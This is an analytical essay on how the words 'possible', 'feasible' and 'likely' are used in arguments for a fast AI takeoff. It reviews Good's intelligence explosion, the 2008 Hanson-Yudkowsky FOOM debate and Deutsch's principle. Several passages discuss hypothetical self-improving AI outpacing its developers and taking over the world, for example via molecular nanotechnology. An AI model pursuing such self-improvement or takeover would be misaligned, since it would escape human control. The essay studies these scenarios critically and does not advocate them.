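# Possible, feasible and likely in arguments for a fast AI takeoff

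## What does it mean to say that a fast AI takeoff is possible?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. A fast takeoff (some writers say "hard takeoff" or "FOOM") is a rise from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI within days to about two years. People who expect a fast takeoff usually expect recursive self-improvement to drive it, but recursive self-improvement can happen without a fast takeoff. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term even for cases where people still do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon dwindle. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a loop that can run through AI agents, people, automated tests and computing infrastructure together, so "self" doesn't have to mean one program rewriting its own code.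 An intelligence explosion is a large acceleration of AI progress caused by recursive self-improvement, and it would not be a fast takeoff if it took twenty years.

The idea goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a 1965 paper by I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing. In a passage that Ord reprints, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good reasoned that such a machine could design even better ones, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

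Good reasons from what "could" happen to what would "unquestionably" happen. That conclusion requires each improvement to be big enough to help with the next. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quote the same sentence and answer that the explosion may not follow, since new ideas may become harder to find or some scarce input may hold up the loop. Good also didn't say how fast the explosion would be. For sixty years, arguments about takeoff have depended on words like his "could", which have several meanings.

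### Kinds of possibility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) opens with a list of sentences that nearly all contain "cannot" or "can", each true for a different reason. Nothing can travel faster than light, because a law of nature forbids it. Nobody can get from London to New York in under an hour, because nobody has built a plane that fast. Fred cannot be the killer, because the evidence shows that he is innocent. Engineers might one day build a fast enough plane, but they won't change the law of nature. In Fred's case, "cannot" is based on what investigators have learned.

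Arguments about takeoff need a term for each of these, plus one more:

- Something is **physically possible** if the laws of nature allow it.
- Something is **technologically feasible** if a path to it exists from a stated starting point, within stated resources and time.
- Something is **epistemically possible** for a person if what that person knows does not rule it out.
- The **probability** of a claim is a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly the evidence supports it.

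Whatever is feasible is physically possible, but the one-hour flight shows that something can be physically possible without being feasible. Epistemic possibility does not follow from either. It varies from person to person and changes as people learn things, while the laws of nature stay the same. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Modality* states more generally that facts about epistemic possibility do not follow from facts about logical, mathematical or metaphysical possibility, or vice versa.

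The digit of pi in decimal place 10^100 illustrates the difference between epistemic and mathematical possibility. Nobody has computed it, so all ten values from 0 to 9 are epistemically possible for everyone alive. Mathematically, only one value is possible, and the other nine are as impossible as 2 + 2 = 5. Someone who says the digit could be a 7 is right in the epistemic sense, but if they conclude that 7 is mathematically possible, they are probably wrong, and the same reasoning would equally support 4 or 9. A sensible person gives each value a probability of 0.1. Computing the digit would change each of those probabilities to 0 or 1 without changing pi.

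The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses Goldbach's conjecture in the same way. The conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Someone who does not know whether it is true can correctly say both that it is possibly true and that it is possibly false. These claims would contradict each other if they were about mathematical possibility.

Philosophers disagree about whose knowledge counts. G. E. Moore's answer was roughly the people in the conversation or, in some contexts, all human beings. Ian Hacking objected in 1967 with a story reproduced in *Belief Contexts and Epistemic Possibility* (Kochiras 2006). The mate of a salvage ship misreads an old log and announces that a wreck may lie in a certain bay. Nobody knows otherwise, but a careful reading of the log would show that the ship went down at least thirty miles further south. Hacking held that the mate had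 said something false. He therefore added the condition that something is possible only if no practicable investigation would show it to be false, as well as nobody knowing that it is false.

That condition looks too strict. Paul Teller replied with the example of an expectant father who says that the child may be a boy and may be a girl. Both statements seem true, though a medical test would refute one of them. Keith DeRose's 1991 version depends more on context. In his version, "It is possible that P" is true if no member of the relevant community knows that P is false and the community has no relevant way of finding that out. The setting of the conversation determines which community and which ways of finding out are relevant. Kochiras rejects the repair altogether. She argues that Hacking confused physical and epistemic possibility, even though he was writing about the distinction. In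 her view, the log shows that the ship could not physically have reached the bay, but it is still epistemically possible for the mate that it did.

The choice between these accounts can affect whether it is true to say "a fast takeoff is possible". Suppose some laboratory could run an experiment next month that would show that self-improvement fizzles out. On Hacking's account, the sentence is already false, even if nobody runs the experiment. On Moore's account, it is true until somebody has the result. But on none of the accounts listed does epistemic possibility imply feasibility, because there may be an obstacle that nobody knows of and that no practicable investigation would find.

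### From "not ruled out" to "achievable"

The faulty argument takes two lines.

> For all we know, rapid self-improvement is achievable.
>
> So rapid self-improvement is achievable.

The second line does not follow, because the evidence researchers have now is consistent with two different worlds. In one, each round of improvement makes the next one easier. In the other, the good ideas run out after three rounds, and no one has got far enough to notice. The premise is true in both worlds because the evidence is the same, but the conclusion is true only in the first. In the premise, "achievable" means "achievable for all we know", and the conclusion drops that qualification. This is modal equivocation, the use of "possible" or "could" in one sense in a premise and in another in the conclusion.

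The argument also proves too much. Discussing arguments for the existence of God, Adams (1988) considered the rule that we should presume any proposition possible until someone proves it impossible. He noticed that the rule supports "a necessary God exists" and "no necessary God exists" equally well, though on the assumptions of the argument the two cannot both be possible. Similarly, for all we know, no path to rapid self-improvement exists, so if "for all we know" were enough to show that takeoff is possible, it would also be enough to show that it is not.

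A failure to find obstacles can still be evidence that a path exists, if people have searched hard in the places where an obstacle would show up. The strength of that evidence depends on the search, so the argument needs a description of the search, which the two-line version lacks.

The slip is hard to spot in ordinary prose because "could" can express either meaning. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) calls full recursive self-improvement "not inevitable" and adds that it "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". This "could" might be epistemic, meaning that Anthropic's evidence does not rule out an early date, or it might mean that an early date is technically feasible. The phrase "not inevitable" does not settle which is meant, since infeasible things are not inevitable either. The epistemic reading is the charitable one, and Anthropic does offer evidence from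 trends in what its own systems can do, but a reader who skims will still come away with the stronger claim that an early date is feasible.

Cunningham and colleagues use the weaker claim safely, writing that their model "does not rule out" a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future and claiming nothing stronger. Sceptics need the same care. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calls the process a "speculative concept", which describes the state of the evidence and leaves open whether a path exists. Readers would have to check the texts of the 2008 debate between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky to tell whether either of them made the slip.

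### From "achievable" to "expected"

Even if someone established that a fast takeoff is feasible, that would not settle whether to expect one. Companies might find it too expensive, governments might forbid it, or a war might cut off the supply of chips. Cunningham and colleagues make this distinction in their definitions. They call AI research automatable when AI can make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers at equal cost, and they note that people might keep doing the work because of regulation or slow adoption.

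Invented numbers show what each mistake costs. Let F be the claim that a fast takeoff is feasible and T the claim that one happens. Say that the evidence gives F a probability of 0.3, and that if F is true, T has a probability of 0.5. If F is false, T cannot happen. Then

P(T) = P(T | F) × P(F) + P(T | not F) × P(not F) = 0.5 × 0.3 + 0 × 0.7 = 0.15.

Someone who treats feasibility as settled replaces the 0.3 with 1 and gets 0.5, more than three times the correct 0.15. Someone who also treats whatever is feasible as certain to happen gets 1. The 0.5 is the probability of a takeoff if one is feasible, and the mistake is to use it as the probability of a takeoff overall. The size of the error depends on how doubtful feasibility was. If F were 0.9, the right answer would be 0.45, and hardly anyone would notice the difference. Keeping the two factors separate also helps because different evidence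 affects each one. A measurement of how fast research ideas run out should change the 0.3, while a treaty that restricts AI research should mostly change the 0.5.

Lara, Lizcano and colleagues (2019) make both mistakes in *The Advent of Technological Singularity*, though about human-level AI rather than the speed of a takeoff. They tried to measure how close the world was to an artificial general intelligence that surpasses people. They listed nine abilities, such as learning, creativity and initiative, and counted an ability as "possible" if no theorem or law of nature prevents a machine from having it. They gave any possible ability a probability of 50%, and raised this to as much as 75% if a working system existed. They then used Bayes' theorem to combine the evidence from seven AI milestones, including Deep Blue's chess victory and AlphaGo. The nine abilities averaged 83%, which they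 reported as the probability that artificial general intelligence will be achieved.

The mistake is to start an ability at 50% because no known theorem rules it out. No known theorem rules out any of the ten values for that far-off digit of pi either, and giving each value 50% would make the total 500%. For two of the nine abilities, including initiative, the final figure was still the opening 50%, so it rested entirely on the absence of a known prohibition. Averaging the figures is also odd, because if general intelligence needs all nine abilities, and they are independent, the figures should be multiplied, which gives about 14%.

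The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view on which a claim is epistemically possible for a person only if its probability, given what the person knows, reaches some threshold. That threshold may be only 1%, so a claim can be possible in this sense and still be very unlikely.

Actual forecasts give a probability and a date, so people can check them. Jack Clark, who heads the Anthropic Institute, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that by the end of 2028 it is "more likely than not" that an AI system will be able to make a better version of itself with complete autonomy. This is a forecast of self-improvement, and a fast takeoff would need more. Good judged an ultraintelligent machine "more probable than not" within the twentieth century, according to an extract in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*. The century ended without one. His "unquestionably"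 concerned what would happen after such a machine existed, so the missed date does not count against that claim.

### Feasible from where, with what, and how fast

Evidence can't count for or against the claim that a fast AI takeoff is feasible until someone specifies a speed, a starting point and the resources available. The same is true of simpler claims about feasibility. For example, getting from London to New York in an hour isn't feasible with the airliners now in service, but it might be with thirty years and a very large budget.

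Writers use "fast takeoff" for very different speeds. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a jump from human-level to vastly superhuman AI within weeks or days, which is at the short end of a range that runs to about two years. Whether a given speed is feasible depends partly on the generation time, Ord's term for how long one trip around the feedback loop takes. If building and testing each new system takes six months, four rounds of improvement fit into two years, but not even one fits into a week. A two-year takeoff might then be feasible, while a one-week takeoff would need either a far shorter loop or an enormous gain in a single round.

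The starting point for a takeoff might be today's AI systems, or AI that already matches the best human researchers. An argument that starts from the second leaves out the progress needed to get there from today's systems. The starting point also includes what developers know how to do, so if a path depends on an idea nobody has had yet, the time it takes to come up with that idea counts toward the length of the path.

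Resources mean chips, electricity, data, money and people. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining only if AI systems can keep it going with no growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. Anthropic writes that the present trend, "given enough compute", points to a system that can build its own successor, which leaves open how much compute is enough and whether anyone will have it. People are the resource authors most often forget to mention, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* says that any claim of autonomous self-improvement must specify how much human involvement remains, and where.

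With the blanks filled in, one claim might be that AI which matches the best human researchers can become far superhuman within six months on a fixed stock of chips. Another might be that the AI systems of late 2026 can become far superhuman within two years, with chip supply growing as it has and people still choosing the experiments. Evidence for one claim may not support the other. From any given starting point, a tighter deadline or a smaller budget cannot raise the probability that a path exists, because anything that can happen within a week can also happen within two years. The 0.3 in the worked example could therefore be reasonable for a two-year deadline but absurdly high for a one-week deadline.

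## Did the 2008 debate turn "not ruled out" into "achievable"?

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the blog posts and comments in which the two argued about AI takeoff in November and December 2008. Der Spiegel (2026) traces the word "foom" back to 2008. Yudkowsky claimed that a fast and local jump in capability was likely at some point in the development of AI. He used "fast" to mean weeks or hours rather than years or decades, and "local" to mean that one system would leave everything else far behind.

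Hanson mostly objected to the claim that the takeoff would be local. He thought historical trends gave people reason to watch for a transition sometime in the next century. It would last several years, and afterward the world economy would grow a hundred to a thousand times faster. Both men therefore took very rapid growth seriously, but they disagreed about what would justify expecting it from a single AI within weeks.

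The claim that a fast takeoff is likely needs more support than the absence of known obstacles. Yudkowsky gave more support in some of his arguments, which are much better than the others.

### UberTool and Engelbart

Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool. People use tools to improve other tools, and sometimes a set of tools can improve one another in a burst. By his count, no more than three such bursts in human history were big and lasting enough to change the growth rate of the world economy. UberTool plans to start another by choosing a promising set of tools and privately using them to improve one another until it can burst out and dominate most industries.

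Hanson asked his readers to imagine they were venture capitalists considering the UberTool plan. The prize is so large that a very small chance of success would justify investing. He then asked what it would take to convince them that UberTool had "even such a tiny chance".

Even a small probability needs evidence, especially when someone is about to multiply it by an enormous payoff. UberTool's plan breaks no law of nature, and nobody can prove that it would fail, but an investor who assigned it a 0.1% chance for those reasons alone would have to fund every grand plan they were offered.

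Hanson also gave a real example, the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to make people better at intellectual work, including improving computers. His team built the tools and used them, and in 1968 they showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. If a small group could get far ahead of everyone else by using its tools to build better ones, this group looked like a strong candidate. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson's explanation was that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why anyone who doubted UberTool should believe in a small team of AI minds that improves itself and takes over the world.

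Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak. If Engelbart overestimated by a factor of ten how much of the labour of writing consists of fighting the typewriter, an expected improvement of 20% would be only 2%, because the rest of the labour happens in parts of the brain that no word processor can reach. A 2% improvement wouldn't make anyone much better at designing the next computer. If each click of the mouse had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point, Yudkowsky wrote, there might have been "a situation on our hands". An AI that could rewrite its own thinking would be working directly on the mental labour that Engelbart's tools couldn't reach.

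One team's failure doesn't show that every self-improvement loop will die out, and Yudkowsky gave a sensible explanation of why this one did. But by his explanation, a loop continues only if each round produces large gains and those gains improve the ability to make further gains. He had shown that AI differs from a computer mouse in a way that matters, but he had not shown that any AI would meet these conditions.

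### The recursion argument

Yudkowsky used "recursion" for a feedback loop from the end of a chain of design back to its beginning. Natural selection designed human brains, and human brains designed machines, but the machines did not redesign the brains. An AI could close that loop. If its programmers ask it for a better way to store memories and it finds one, it can install the improvement in itself. This meaning is narrower than Ord's use of "recursive self-improvement", and Yudkowsky complained about people who stretched the term to cover farming and science.

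He expressed the change as a swap of equations:

y = f(t) becomes dy/dt = f(y).

Here y is the amount of progress so far and t is time. In the first equation, progress depends only on how much time has passed. In the second, the speed of progress depends on how much has already been made. If a bondholder spends the interest, the total they receive grows in a straight line, y = m·t. If they reinvest it, the equation is dy/dt = m·y, and the total grows exponentially.

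Yudkowsky's more dramatic example uses Moore's Law, which he takes to mean that computer speed doubles every eighteen months. Suppose the chip engineers are software running on their own newest chips. The first doubling takes eighteen months. The engineers now think twice as fast, so the next takes nine months, then four and a half. However many doublings there are, the total stays below thirty-six months. The continuous version is dy/dt = e^y, and its solution, y = −ln(C − t), goes to infinity as t approaches the constant C. Yudkowsky said that the laws of physics would stop the real process well short of infinity, and that the scenario was "not the tiniest bit realistic". He offered it to show what a strong feedback loop does to a growth curve.

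Yudkowsky was just as clear that a self-improvement loop can stall. An optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, might become 50% faster when run on its own code. But it would be no better at finding further improvements, so it would never improve again. EURISKO, which the AI researcher Douglas Lenat built in the 1980s, could modify its own rules of thumb. Some of the modified rules worked better and produced a few more improvements, but then the process stopped. Yudkowsky compared the difference between loops that stall and loops that keep going to a nuclear pile. If each neutron leads to 0.9994 more, the reaction dies away, but if each leads to 1.0006 more, it grows until something stops it.

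From this he concluded that a self-improving AI should either "flatline or FOOM". He described a gradual takeoff as an extremely narrow keyhole, because it would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns.

The mathematics doesn't make the keyhole between stalling and exploding narrow. In a comment to Hanson, Yudkowsky listed several functions that could go through his swap, including the logarithm, which gives dy/dt = log y. From any starting point above y = 1, y then rises forever, a little faster than a straight line. If the speed of progress is instead proportional to the square root of y, y eventually grows roughly as the square of time, and neither case needs fine tuning.

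In Yudkowsky's more defensible version, an AI's progress would miss the *human* timescale, so people would find it either too slow to notice or too fast to follow. A smooth curve could also fit that description. But the equations contain no days or years, so the claim has to rest on evidence about how fast real improvements come. Yudkowsky used historical evidence, arguing that evolution had improved brains at a steady or rising pace, and that people with more or less constant brains had then improved technology at an accelerating pace. He also admitted that jumps and bottlenecks would make it impossible to predict a takeoff quantitatively.

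Yudkowsky did suggest testing a loop's strength by changing its output and seeing whether the rate of progress changes. He guessed that if Intel's engineers had computers from ten years in the future, Moore's Law would speed up only slightly, with a doubling time of seventeen months instead of eighteen. If that is right, the chip industry in 2008 was not yet a strong loop, and its steady growth is little evidence of what a strong loop would do. Hanson noted that the chip expert Jed Harris seemed to disagree. If engineers do depend heavily on the latest chips, then a strong loop had already been running for decades and had produced nothing faster than steady exponential growth, which would be evidence against Yudkowsky's view. The two men left this unresolved, although people at a chip company could have helped them answer it.

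The recursion argument is a good reason not to extend an old trend past the point where an AI starts improving its own ability to improve. It does not show that a real AI's improvements would cascade. Yudkowsky's post describes the transition in one sentence, in which programmers push the AI along until it "eventually" becomes sophisticated enough for its improvements to cascade. He gave no date or budget, and remarked that when researchers of the time pushed on their designs, mainly nothing happened. Both self-modifying programs he described had stopped improving.

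People disagreed even about why EURISKO stalled. Lenat decided that AI systems learn slowly because they know so little, and he moved on to Cyc, a project to enter common knowledge into a computer by hand. Hanson found Lenat's explanation plausible. If Lenat was right, an AI that rewrites its own design is working on the wrong bottleneck, and its self-improvement loop will be weak. Yudkowsky thought Cyc was hopeless because it stored English words with no understanding behind them, but that criticism doesn't explain why EURISKO stalled.

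### What Yudkowsky allowed and what he excluded

Yudkowsky recommended asking about the future "Is this possibility allowed to happen, or is it prohibited?" instead of "What will happen?". He meant the question to guard against relying entirely on one story, though out of context it looks like an invitation to treat whatever isn't prohibited as a real prospect. He had already shown how he used the question.

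In an earlier post he had listed three paths he thought were permitted. On the first, programmers with partial insight build a mind that is less clever than they are but much faster, and it improves itself to human level and then far beyond. On the second, programmers who understand intelligence deeply build a mind that can modify itself precisely, and they keep it safe by holding it back where necessary. On the third, which is slow, programmers build a mind that can't handle modifying itself, and they improve it through their own efforts, perhaps as far as the ability of an average human.

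Yudkowsky called the slow path "not ruled out by any effect I can see". He thought it less likely than the others and said it would count against him to some degree if it happened. He was keeping open an outcome he didn't favour, and he didn't call it achievable or probable, even though this is the passage where a reader would most expect "not ruled out" to become "achievable". The charge in its plainest form therefore doesn't apply to him. Events so far also fit the slow path fairly well, since Der Spiegel reported in 2026 that AI models had improved only with external input such as training data.

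Yudkowsky had written about a similar fallacy. In his 2008 post *But There's Still a Chance, Right?*, he recalls telling a man who didn't believe in evolution that humans and chimpanzees share 98% of their DNA. The man suggested that this might be a coincidence. Yudkowsky put the odds against that at something like two to the power of 750 million to one, and the man replied with what became the post's title. The man was right in a sense, but a chance that small is no reason to believe a claim.

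A short exchange in the comments is even better evidence. Hanson said that anyone counting on powerful future insights has to ask how often such insights occur and how many are needed, and that AI's record so far wasn't encouraging. Yudkowsky answered that whether compact insights exist and whether anyone is likely to obtain them in reasonable time are "very different questions" that should be considered separately and in order. His distinction is nearly the same as the one between possibility and feasibility.

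He was less careful about the outcomes he excluded. He wrote that some things "shouldn't happen", such as an AI improving itself from stupidity to the level of a very smart human and then stopping, or programmers pushing an AI smoothly past human level without any intelligence explosion. He also ruled out Hanson's scenario, as he understood it, in which a large population of specialised AIs trade knowledge and skills and the whole economy speeds up together.

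Yudkowsky said he wanted to call a gradual takeoff "ruled out by observed history", apart from some "small conceivable loopholes". One loophole was that the intelligent design of minds might run into diminishing returns even though blind evolution had not. This loophole was not small, because it was close to what Hanson believed, and history offered little evidence against it, since nobody had watched an intelligent designer improve a mind. Yudkowsky dismissed it because he could see no reasonable way for the curves to combine into a gradual takeoff. But failing to see a way is weak evidence that none exists when the search has been short. This comes much closer to a modal slip than anything he wrote about what was permitted, though it makes a slow takeoff look impossible rather than making a fast one look achievable. Even a successful case against slow takeoff would not have ruled out the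 flatline.

### Who has to show diminishing returns?

Much of the debate was about whether improvements to a mind get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Yudkowsky put the burden of proof on his critics. He compared the idea that an intelligent designer would make the easy improvements and then stall to a curve made up "out of thin air", and he said that tuning such a law to give a gentle takeoff was like adding to a fairy tale. Later he asked Hanson, "What argument is there for fundamentally diminishing returns?" He said that human economies slow down because of poor incentives, unwieldy organisations, regulation and taxes, and that a single mind would not plausibly have these problems.

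The lack of proof that returns diminish doesn't show that they don't. Hanson could have asked for an argument that returns don't diminish, and if the lack of an answer had settled the question, whoever asked first would have won.

Hanson answered that whoever is improving something, whether a company or a mind, tends to make the easy improvements early and be left with the hard ones. This is a good general reason to expect diminishing returns, but it doesn't show how steep they are. An explosion can still happen if, with each round, the AI's ability to find improvements grows faster than the difficulty of finding them. Hanson seems to have accepted this, since he wrote that a real FOOM would need a loop "much stronger than contrary muting effects".

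Besides appealing to the burden of proof, Yudkowsky compared human brains with chimpanzee brains and concluded that natural selection had met no diminishing returns on the way to human intelligence. Hanson said he did not yet understand this argument. Yudkowsky then explained that returns must diminish eventually, but that human intelligence has many visible flaws, so an AI could surpass the human level just by correcting them. He said scientists spend most of their time chasing red herrings, clinging to silly ideas or going to the bathroom, and estimated that cutting all of that out would make the thinking part of science at least a thousand times faster.

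Hanson replied that a person can notice an overweight bumper without having any idea how to build a car. He granted that evolution's clumsiness suggests substantial improvements remain to be found, but wrote that it is no evidence of how easy it will be to find a large number of powerful ones quickly.

Hanson was right about this, and it is the most important point either of them made about feasibility. The flaws in human thinking are evidence that better minds are possible, but a fast takeoff also requires someone or something to find the better designs, one after another, within a short time. Yudkowsky had himself separated the question of whether better minds are possible from the question of whether they can be found quickly. When Hanson pressed him on how quickly they could be found, he answered with evidence that they are possible.

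Hanson also estimated how much improvement a takeover would require. He considered an AI system that finds twenty deep insights, each of which doubles its effectiveness and so gives it just enough extra ability to find the next. Together they multiply its power by about a million. Hanson said this was nowhere near enough, because an unimportant program would have to improve by more than twenty orders of magnitude before it could take over the world. Yudkowsky thought that was too much improvement for one week. He imagined some years of work to bring the AI to a critical point, then two to six orders of magnitude of improvement before it developed molecular nanotechnology, and more after that. Six orders of magnitude is a factor of a million, so on Yudkowsky's figures the twenty insights that Hanson thought far too few would be enough to get the AI to nanotechnology.

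The two therefore disagreed more about how much improvement a takeover requires than about anything in the growth equations. Hanson wanted evidence that a dense sequence of such insights existed. He had seen AI researchers repeatedly reuse the same few designs.

Neither man could win the debate by default. Someone who says a fast takeoff is likely needs evidence that improvements will come quickly enough, and someone who says it is very unlikely needs evidence that they won't. A person who is unsure needs neither, but Yudkowsky had said "likely", so he needed evidence that improvements would come quickly enough.

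Yudkowsky was also inconsistent about when the present is a guide to the future. He objected to Hanson's economy of trading AIs that the AI programs of 2008 shared almost no learned content, and said that anyone who expected this to change would have to make the case. But the day before, when writing about speed, he had said that present life was "no good indicator of things to come". He could reply that recursion is a specific reason for growth to depart from its past trend. But Hanson described a future in which AI developers settle on common designs, and that would be a specific reason for AIs to share more learned content.

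### From models that explode to a world that does

During the dot-com boom, start-ups were notorious for "hockey-stick" forecasts, in which sales grow slowly for a while and then shoot up. Hanson imagined a firm that defends such a forecast with mathematics. The firm studies many models of demand for its product and finds that in almost all of them, demand grows either much more slowly than the interest rate or much faster. A million-dollar investment would lose most of its value in the slow models and bring in billions in the fast ones. The firm argues that the investment is therefore a bargain even if there is only a 0.1% chance that the true model is one of the fast ones.

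A 0.1% chance of $5 billion is worth $5 million on paper, which is more than the stake, but there is no reason given to believe the 0.1%. The firm's analysts chose which models to write down, so the share of models that explode reflects their choices, and very few million-dollar investments have ever returned billions. "Flatline or FOOM" has the same weakness if anyone takes it as a guide to probability, because sorting the equations into two groups doesn't give either group a 50% chance, or even a 0.1% chance. Hanson claimed only that the ability to find models with explosions in them "says little about if it will actually happen", not that things never explode.

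Yudkowsky agreed that the vast majority of AIs wouldn't show hockey-stick growth, and said that a good AI design was harder to create than Microsoft's business plan. But he argued that because Microsoft and Google exist, no universal law of diminishing returns prevents a company from taking off, however many foolish claims other companies have made. This is true, and it would refute the claim that explosive growth can't happen. But Hanson had asked how often it happens and how anyone could tell in advance, and the existence of Microsoft does little to answer those questions.

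Behind this was a disagreement about which models to trust. Hanson thought new theories are far too easy to invent, so people should test them on familiar cases with plenty of data before applying them to the distant future. Economists already knew many loops in which one kind of growth helps another. For instance, cheaper transport widens markets, and wider markets allow more specialisation, which leads to better transport. Dozens of such loops run at once, yet total growth is usually steady and exponential, with rare jumps to a faster rate. A modeller who includes only two factors that speed each other up can get a model in which growth goes to infinity.

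Yudkowsky replied that the historical data also fit more than one theory. Moore's Law might be exponential in calendar time or in the time that researchers spend thinking. Past chip data can't distinguish between the two because all researchers so far have had human brains. The two theories would give different predictions only if the researchers themselves sped up. He also asked why his model of fast researchers was "unvetted" when Hanson's 1998 paper on economic growth with machine intelligence was another new model of a world nobody had seen. Hanson said that his approach came from standard growth theory, and that the specialists who had spent decades testing such models were the best judges. Yudkowsky objected that all of those specialists' experience was with human beings.

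Yudkowsky was right that Hanson had no clear criterion for "vetted". But if the record fits both readings of Moore's Law equally well, it doesn't support the explosive one, and Yudkowsky's only reason for preferring thinking time to calendar time was a hunch about causation, though a reasonable one. Hanson's objection succeeds against anyone who treats the existence of explosive models as evidence that an explosion is likely. It is weaker as evidence that one is unlikely, because start-ups are just one possible comparison. Yudkowsky thought the right comparisons were the origin of life and the origin of human minds, each of which changed the world far more than any company has. Hanson asked why anyone should accept that list, and with only two events on it, the conclusion depends almost entirely on which events are chosen.

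### Antipredictions about speed

Yudkowsky also argued for speed with what he called an "antiprediction", a claim that sounds startling but only reflects a refusal to favour any particular answer. He illustrated it with a man in Australia who was asked about his chances in a new lottery. "Fifty–fifty," the man said, "either I win or I don't." He had given equal probability to winning and losing, when he should have given it to each of the millions of possible combinations of balls. The antiprediction here is "You won't win the lottery", which sounds like a bold forecast but follows from counting the combinations.

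Yudkowsky said that the speed of a takeoff was a similar case. A 2-gigahertz processor performs about 10^15 sequential operations in a week and about 10^19 in a century. People feel that a takeoff should last between a week and a century because human affairs happen in that range. But the range is a narrow band on a scale that runs from the Planck time, an extremely short natural unit in physics, to the age of the universe. He therefore argued that an AI that takes off at all will probably do so in less than a week or more than a century.

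The hidden assumption is that every tenfold range of durations is equally likely. If so, the chance that the duration is between a week and a century is the width of that range, four orders of magnitude, divided by the width of the whole scale. The chance therefore depends on where the scale begins and ends.

| Where the scale begins and ends | Orders of magnitude | Chance of a takeoff between a week and a century |
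|---|---|---|
| Planck time to the age of the universe | about 60 | 4/60, or 7% |
| One processor operation to the age of the universe | about 27 | 4/27, or 15% |
| Half a second to about 16,000 years | 12 | 4/12, or 33% |

Yudkowsky mentioned the sixty-order scale, but it can't be right. A single operation at 2 gigahertz lasts about 10^34 Planck times, so more than half of the scale covers takeoffs that would end before the processor had completed one operation. Removing those doubles the chance of a takeoff on a human timescale, and a twelve-order scale raises it to one in three. Someone who thinks an AI must run experiments or wait for training to finish would exclude even more of the shortest takeoffs.

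An even spread over orders of magnitude is only one choice of scale. If we instead spread the probability evenly over years, from half a second to 16,000 years, the chance that the takeoff lasts more than a century is over 99%. In the lottery, we have a physical reason to treat the combinations as equally likely, because a machine mixes the balls. We have no such reason for takeoff speeds, so Yudkowsky's choice of scale was much like that of the man who divided the lottery into winning and not winning.

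He admitted that this was "a pretty naive version of the timescale story". Hanson said it made him feel like the woman in the Monty Python sketch who is cowed into giving up her liver after hearing how vast the universe is. The antiprediction is a fair warning that human intuitions about speed are parochial, but it fails as a way of estimating the speed of a takeoff. It was never meant to show that a takeoff would happen, because it covers only the AIs that do take off.

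In one place, Yudkowsky assumes feasibility without saying so. He wrote that if the first AI to take off turns out to need more than a century, one with a shorter timescale will overtake it. This would be a good argument if a faster kind of AI were known to be achievable, but if every achievable kind is slow, there will be no faster AI to overtake the first. The antiprediction can't show that a faster kind is achievable, because its probabilities express ignorance about which speeds are achievable.

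Yudkowsky said afterwards that his main case didn't depend on a takeoff lasting a week, and that two years would be short enough. Two years is about 10^17 operations, in the middle of the band he had called a narrow target. If the antiprediction is right, a two-year takeoff is improbable too.

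## What do physics and the human brain show to be achievable?

When Hanson and Yudkowsky debated AI takeoff again in 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street, a man in the audience asked whether someone could take over the world with an object the size of the room, brought back by time machine from a thousand years in the future. Hanson said he had no doubt of it. Yudkowsky held up his phone and asked whether an object that small would be enough, and Hanson thought it probably would.

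So both men believed that physics allows machines far more powerful than anything that existed in 2011. They disagreed about how anyone would get such a machine without the time machine. Some people think more follows from physical possibility. The best argument for their view starts from a general principle about the laws of nature and adds existence proofs, which are real examples showing that a kind of thing is possible.

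### Deutsch's principle

The physicist David Deutsch holds that either the laws of nature forbid a physical change or people could bring it about, "given the right knowledge". *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, an essay on his ideas, quotes this principle, which he calls the "momentous dichotomy". *All Problems Are Solvable* gives Sam Harris's account of the reasoning, from a conversation with Deutsch. If people with complete knowledge still couldn't do something, that limit would itself be a regularity of nature, and a law of nature would explain it.

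The principle shows that rapid self-improvement is achievable only if no law forbids it, including laws nobody has discovered, so the absence of a known law is not enough. Harris's reasoning makes this requirement very demanding. If good ideas for improving AI always ran out after a few rounds, that would be a regularity of nature too, and so would count as a law that forbids a takeoff. To know that no such law exists, we would already have to know that the ideas don't run out.

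The phrase "given the right knowledge" is a bigger problem, because it covers both people who have the knowledge and people who still have to find it. No law of physics prevents a burglar from opening a safe with a twelve-digit code in ten seconds, and a burglar who knows the code will do so. One who has to try the codes in turn, at one per second, could need almost 32,000 years.

In a passage from his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, reposted as *The Principle of Optimism*, Deutsch argues that every disease has a possible cure, apart from some brain damage that has destroyed the patient's personality. His reason is that a sick person is a physical object, and no law of physics rules out turning it into the same person in good health. But he accepts that people may lack the knowledge, time or wealth to do it. His dichotomy also applies to any given deadline and budget, so either physics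 forbids solving a problem within those limits or a way to do it exists. Even when a way exists, a patient can die because nobody has found it.

Applied to AI, the dichotomy would be that either physics forbids going from the systems of late 2026 to far superhuman AI within two years, or some sequence of actions would achieve it. That sequence might begin with an engineer happening to type in a design that nobody understands yet. So even if such a sequence exists, it doesn't follow that any engineer or AI system could find the design in time.

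The gap between possible and feasible is especially wide for a takeoff, because recursive self-improvement is a search for knowledge. Anyone who already had the design for a far superhuman AI could build it, and would not need a machine that improves itself. To say "given the right knowledge" is therefore to assume that the search is over, when the dispute is about how long it would take, what it would cost and who, if anyone, would finish it. That could be one AI system, a large laboratory or several generations of scientists.

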